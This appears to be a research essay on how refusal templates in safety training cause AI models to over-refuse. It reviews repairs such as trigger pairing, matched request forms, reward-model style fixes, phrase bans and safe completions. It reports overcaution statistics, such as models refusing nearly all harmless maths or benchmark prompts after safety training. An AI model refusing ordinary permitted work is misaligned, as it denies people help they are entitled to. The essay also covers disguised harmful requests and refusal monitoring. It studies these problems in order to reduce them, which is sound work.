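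| **Unsound reason** | I understand your worry, but don't read them, because she is younger than you. | She is younger than you, so don't read them. Your worry is understandable. |

Every training dilemma would mention both consent and age. The other person would be younger in every case where they have not agreed and the right advice is "don't", and older in every case where they have agreed and the right advice is "go ahead". Both facts would then predict the verdict equally well, so the model could learn which one matters only from the stated reason. The fixed pattern would appear only in answers that advise against something, as in most refusal data.

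The test dilemmas would separate consent from age. In one, an older flatmate has not agreed to lend a car. In another, a younger cousin has asked the user to open a letter. A model that relies on consent would get both right, and one that relies on age would get both wrong. The table shows how accuracy on such cases should change after training.

| What the model learns | Sound, fixed | Sound, varied | Unsound, fixed | Unsound, varied |
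|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reasons | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| The pattern and its usual verdict | Lower | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| A generally careful character | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| The reasons, with help from the pattern | Much higher | Higher | Much lower | Lower |

The third possibility resembles Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the stories' effect, which is that reading about well-behaved AIs changes the character the model expects an AI to have. If that were the whole explanation, even answers with bad reasons would help, as long as they sounded conscientious. The fourth would resemble the effect of "Okay" in mathematics, where a fixed opening led to better work because of what had followed it in training.

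Let *a* be a model's accuracy, with subscripts for sound (*S*) or unsound (*U*) reasons and a fixed (*F*) or varied (*V*) pattern. The effects of the reasons and of the pattern, and the interaction between them, are

$$E_{\text{reason}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{SF} + a_{SV}) - (a_{UF} + a_{UV})\big],$$

$$E_{\text{pattern}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{SF} + a_{UF}) - (a_{SV} + a_{UV})\big],$$

$$I = (a_{SF} - a_{UF}) - (a_{SV} - a_{UV}).$$

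If the four accuracies are independent and equally precise, the interaction has twice the standard error of either main effect. Detecting that the pattern helps would therefore take about four times as many test cases as detecting an equally large effect of the reasons. It would also take several training runs for each model.

The test should include tasks in which the model acts with tools, because testing only its advice would repeat the format of the training data. In about half the cases, the right choice should be to break a rule or help someone break it, so that a model can't succeed by always deferring. Training a fifth model on the verdicts without reasons would show what the reasons add. All five models should also answer ordinary logic problems, since training on bad reasons could damage reasoning in general.

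Anthropic could take an easier first step with data it already has. Annotators could label the discourse relations in the difficult-advice answers before and after rewriting, while other people judge the reasons without knowing which version they are reading. If the rewriting improved the reasons but left the discourse patterns as varied as before, the fall from 19% to 1% would be much stronger evidence that the model learned from the content.

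## How can the data be changed, and at what cost?

Developers can change their data without waiting for those experiments. A template does harm through what a model learns to associate with it, so it helps to compare repairs by the association each should break.

| Change to the training | Association it should break |
|---|---|
| Remove or vary the refusal statement | Suspicious words and a stock opening |
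| Add harmless versions of harmful requests | Harmless parts of a request and refusal |
| Put harmful and harmless requests in the same forms | An unusual form and refusal |
| Add preference pairs that penalize a feature of style | That feature and a high reward |
| Ban a phrase | None, since a ban only blocks the phrase |
| Reward partial help that is safe | A sensitive topic and an all-or-nothing answer |

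### Harmless parts of harmful requests

A refusal trigger, as Xue and colleagues define it, is what remains of a harmful training prompt once the signs of harmful intent are gone, such as "Can you help me" in the request for a fake testimonial video. Developers usually mix in harmless examples, so that training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum \ell(x_h, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum \ell(x_b, \text{helpful answer}),$$

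where ℓ is the loss on one example, *x<sub>h</sub>* a harmful prompt, *x<sub>b</sub>* a harmless one and α the weight on safety. If the harmless prompts come from a general dataset, few of them share events or phrasing with the harmful ones, so they do little to undo the association.

To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each prompt before rewriting it. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely". They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. The high refusal rates given at the start are for these rewrites, some of which add reassuring words such as "legally and securely".

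Xue and colleagues also looked for the association inside Llama 2. They compared the model's internal state *h* at the end of an ordinary prompt *q* with its state at the end of each trigger *t*, averaging the cosine similarity over the set Λ of layers from the 15th upwards:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,t) = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{l \in \Lambda} \cos\big(h_l(q), h_l(t)\big).$$

Prompts the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than prompts it answered. This fits the account but doesn't establish it, because the model's internal state at the end of a prompt may already reflect the coming refusal, which would make any two refused prompts look alike. Measuring the similarity before safety training would avoid this problem.

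The repair is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use them as the harmless examples. The researchers compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca. These are the results for supervised fine-tuning of a Llama 3 model without safety training:

| Test | Before training | Alpaca | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refuses hard harmless requests (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
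| Refuses school mathematics | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Complies with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The triggers prevented many false refusals and slightly reduced safety. But the comparison probably overstates their benefit, because the control model refused 96% of mathematics problems after training on thousands of ordinary instructions, which suggests that its training data was badly balanced. In a version with reinforcement learning, where the Alpaca model refused no mathematics problems, the triggers still reduced refusals on another set of harmless prompts from 67% to 18%. However, the model trained with triggers complied with 25% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 8% for the Alpaca model.

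The method from Xue and colleagues undoes only part of the increase in false refusals caused by safety training. Across four combinations of model and training method and five benchmarks of harmless prompts, the repaired model refused more often than the original in 16 of 20 comparisons. These results mostly contradict the paper's claim that the method brings false refusals below the original model's level.

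Better evidence for the association comes from varying how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. When the researchers used looser paraphrases of the triggers, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%, about as high as with Alpaca. Harmless examples seem to help most when they closely resemble the harmful ones.

### Same form, different intent

People sometimes disguise a harmful request by changing its form, and developers respond by training models on disguised requests. If only the harmful requests are disguised, a model can learn to refuse because of the disguise. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven forms. Each training answer first restates the disguised request plainly, then gives the model's own response to the plain version.

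The results for Qwen2.5-7B separate the parts of this design. A high rate is good for harmful requests and bad for harmless ones.

| Training | Refuses reworded harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Plain harmless requests added | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Harmless requests in the same forms | 43.6% | 76.0% |
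| Plain harmless requests, with restatement | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Same forms, with restatement | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Same forms, restatement and consistency penalty | 46.7% | 17.4% |

Matching the forms did not reduce false refusals by itself. They fell below the original level only when the researchers added a penalty for inconsistent decisions. It uses a score *s*, the log-probability of the likeliest refusing token minus that of the likeliest answering token, measured just after the restatement. For three forms of one request, training reduces

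$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\big(\mathrm{Var}(s) + \gamma\,[\,m \mp \bar{s}\,]_+\big),$$

where [*a*]<sub>+</sub> is *a* if positive and zero otherwise, and the sign is minus for harmful requests and plus for harmless ones. The variance term makes the decision the same across forms, and the last term pushes the average score past a margin *m* in the right direction. Each term was much less effective alone, with false refusals at 74.5% and 48.7%.

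The improvement in false refusals depends on the settings, the model and the benchmark. Only one of the settings tried for *m* and γ brought false refusals on OR-Bench below the original rate. With the same training data, false refusals rose by 8 points in Llama and 12 in Mistral. On XSTest, by contrast, Qwen refused more of the harmless prompts after training (16.3%, up from 10.7%), while Llama refused slightly fewer. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by more than 5 points in Qwen and Llama but rose in Mistral.

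The safety gain was more consistent. Averaged over the three models, the success rate of 15 kinds of attack absent from training fell from 47% to 12%.

The restatement is itself a template, but it comes before both refusals and helpful answers, so it doesn't predict which will follow.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Reward models can also learn associations with style, and developers can test for them by changing one feature of an answer at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions would share any quirks introduced by rewriting. Averaged over the five features, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of these pairs.

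The training data probably explain some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

To weaken these associations, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark for reward models barely changed.

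| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The last two got worse because they hadn't needed a penalty. Compared with people, the reward models already favoured lists about as often and sycophantic answers less often. Developers should therefore compare a reward model's preference with people's before trying to correct it.

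The reward model also learns from the new pairs to treat the added feature as a sign of a bad answer, rather than to ignore it, because the feature was added to the answer that was already worse. If developers did this with "I understand that...", the reward model might learn to penalize an acknowledgement even when a user is distressed. Adding the acknowledgement to both answers would be gentler, because its effect would largely cancel out. Nobody appears to have tried either method on refusals. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model with their repaired reward models, so the effect on its writing is unknown.

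### Banning phrases

Developers can also leave the associations alone and block the phrase. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, do this while the model is writing. When a banned phrase appears, their program returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and lets the model choose again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s},$$

before rescaling, where *s* runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a near-total ban). This method removed every banned phrase but cut the speed of generation by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

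Training a model not to use banned phrases avoids the delay of blocking them during generation. One method trains only on the token where a banned phrase would begin, making several alternatives more likely than that token. In Gemma 3, this removed 83% to 92% of banned phrases and left writing quality almost unchanged. DPO on the same data removed 80% to 82%, but writing quality fell from 67.8 to between 54.6 and 63.0 on a 100-point scale.

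A ban of this kind blocks a phrase by its form, whether or not the context needs it. With a pattern for "not X, but Y", the program reduced the form to zero in a small Qwen model. But nearly half of the uses that Peng and colleagues classified in models' writing were substantive, and a total ban would remove those too. The model might also switch to another contrast form.

A weaker ban allows a phrase when the model has no good alternative, such as "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries. At *s* = 0.4, the program removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them. However, a model that overuses corrective contrast may be just as confident in using it when there is nothing to correct, so its confidence is a poor measure of whether the phrase is needed.

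Banning a refusal formula could be dangerous, because if the program blocks "I'm sorry, but I can't", the next most probable opening might begin a helpful answer to a harmful request. Paech and colleagues tested writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but not safety.

### More than two kinds of answer

Refusal training mostly teaches a model either to help fully or to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

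OpenAI's researchers instead taught models three forms of answer: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, while a refusal can earn a reward by offering useful alternatives.

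The researchers trained two versions of a reasoning model that differed only in the method of safety training, then tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition.

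Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The measured downside was a small increase in unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal acts, though the researchers think these failures were probably less severe.

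Safe completions widen the range of answers but don't necessarily remove templates. In the paper's example, GPT-5 apologizes, declines, gives a reason and lists other ways to help, which is close to the sequence in many older refusals. Rewarding alternatives could make that sequence more common, but the researchers did not measure how much the answers varied. *ALTSTEER* (2026) could have the same side effect because it also aims for explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

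### Reasons to keep a clear refusal

Users can tell from a plain refusal that the model has withheld something, so they can look elsewhere, but they don't necessarily prefer this kind of response. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 answers to requests with an assigned harmless or malicious motive. Among the ways of withholding help, they liked partial compliance best, where the model gives general information without saying that it is declining. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

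But the researchers designed partial compliance to create an "illusion of compliance", so users may not realize that the answer is deliberately incomplete. The participants liked full compliance even more, including when they played a malicious user, so their ratings aren't enough to decide how a safe model should answer. Refusals with an explanation did slightly better than those that redirected the user, particularly on transparency. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. These findings support giving a clear refusal with a reason.

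Uniform refusals are also easy to monitor. According to *SDialog* (2025), the chat version of Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token had an average probability of only 0.26. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) trained a simple classifier on first-token probabilities alone. It identified refusals with an F1 of 98.7% to 99.9% in seven models. A developer could use such a classifier to stop stock refusals early and save computing costs.

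That test was easy because the harmful prompts were blatant and most of the others were ordinary. It had no set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so it doesn't show that a monitor could distinguish justified refusals from false ones.

Developers can monitor refusals without requiring a fixed refusal sentence. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) adds one special token before refusals and another before ordinary answers, and can use different tokens for different reasons to refuse. But a token at the start commits the model early, much as opening with "I'm sorry" does. Putting the token at the end should reduce the risk of early commitment, but developers could then no longer stop a refusal early.

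### A worked choice

Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 refusals in a dataset open with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The developer wants fewer false refusals but also wants users to know when the model has declined.

Kim and Kim's results seem to favour deleting the sentence, but deletion can leave a refusal unclear or turn it into an answer. A better first choice is to move the refusal after a reason specific to the request:

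> Reading your sister's messages without her agreement would be spying on her, so I won't help with that. You could tell her what you have noticed and ask how she is.

For Llama on XSTest, moving the statement to the end produced about two-thirds of the gain from deleting it, though nobody has tested combining this move with request-specific reasons. The new order could also become a template, so writers should offer an alternative only when a useful one exists.

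Next, the developer should pair each refused request with a harmless version that gets a helpful answer. In this case, the sister might be in hospital and have asked the user to read her messages aloud. The helpful answer could begin "Since she has asked you to read them...", so that it and the refusal both open with the fact that decides the case. People should check the harmless versions, because a model that rewrites harmful requests may leave some of the harm in.

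The developer can then train four models, several times each: one on the original data, one on data with the statement moved, one on data with the twins added, and one on data with both changes. The tests should include XSTest, OR-Bench, harmful requests in plain and disguised forms, and a check that readers can tell when the model has refused. Detecting small safety losses requires many prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 4%, the developer would need about 1,100 independent harmful prompts for each model.

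If the twins alone remove most of the false refusals, the developer should keep the familiar opening, because it is clear to users and easy to monitor. If false refusals remain common, moving the statement later is worth losing an early signal, as long as harmful compliance stays within a limit set before the test.
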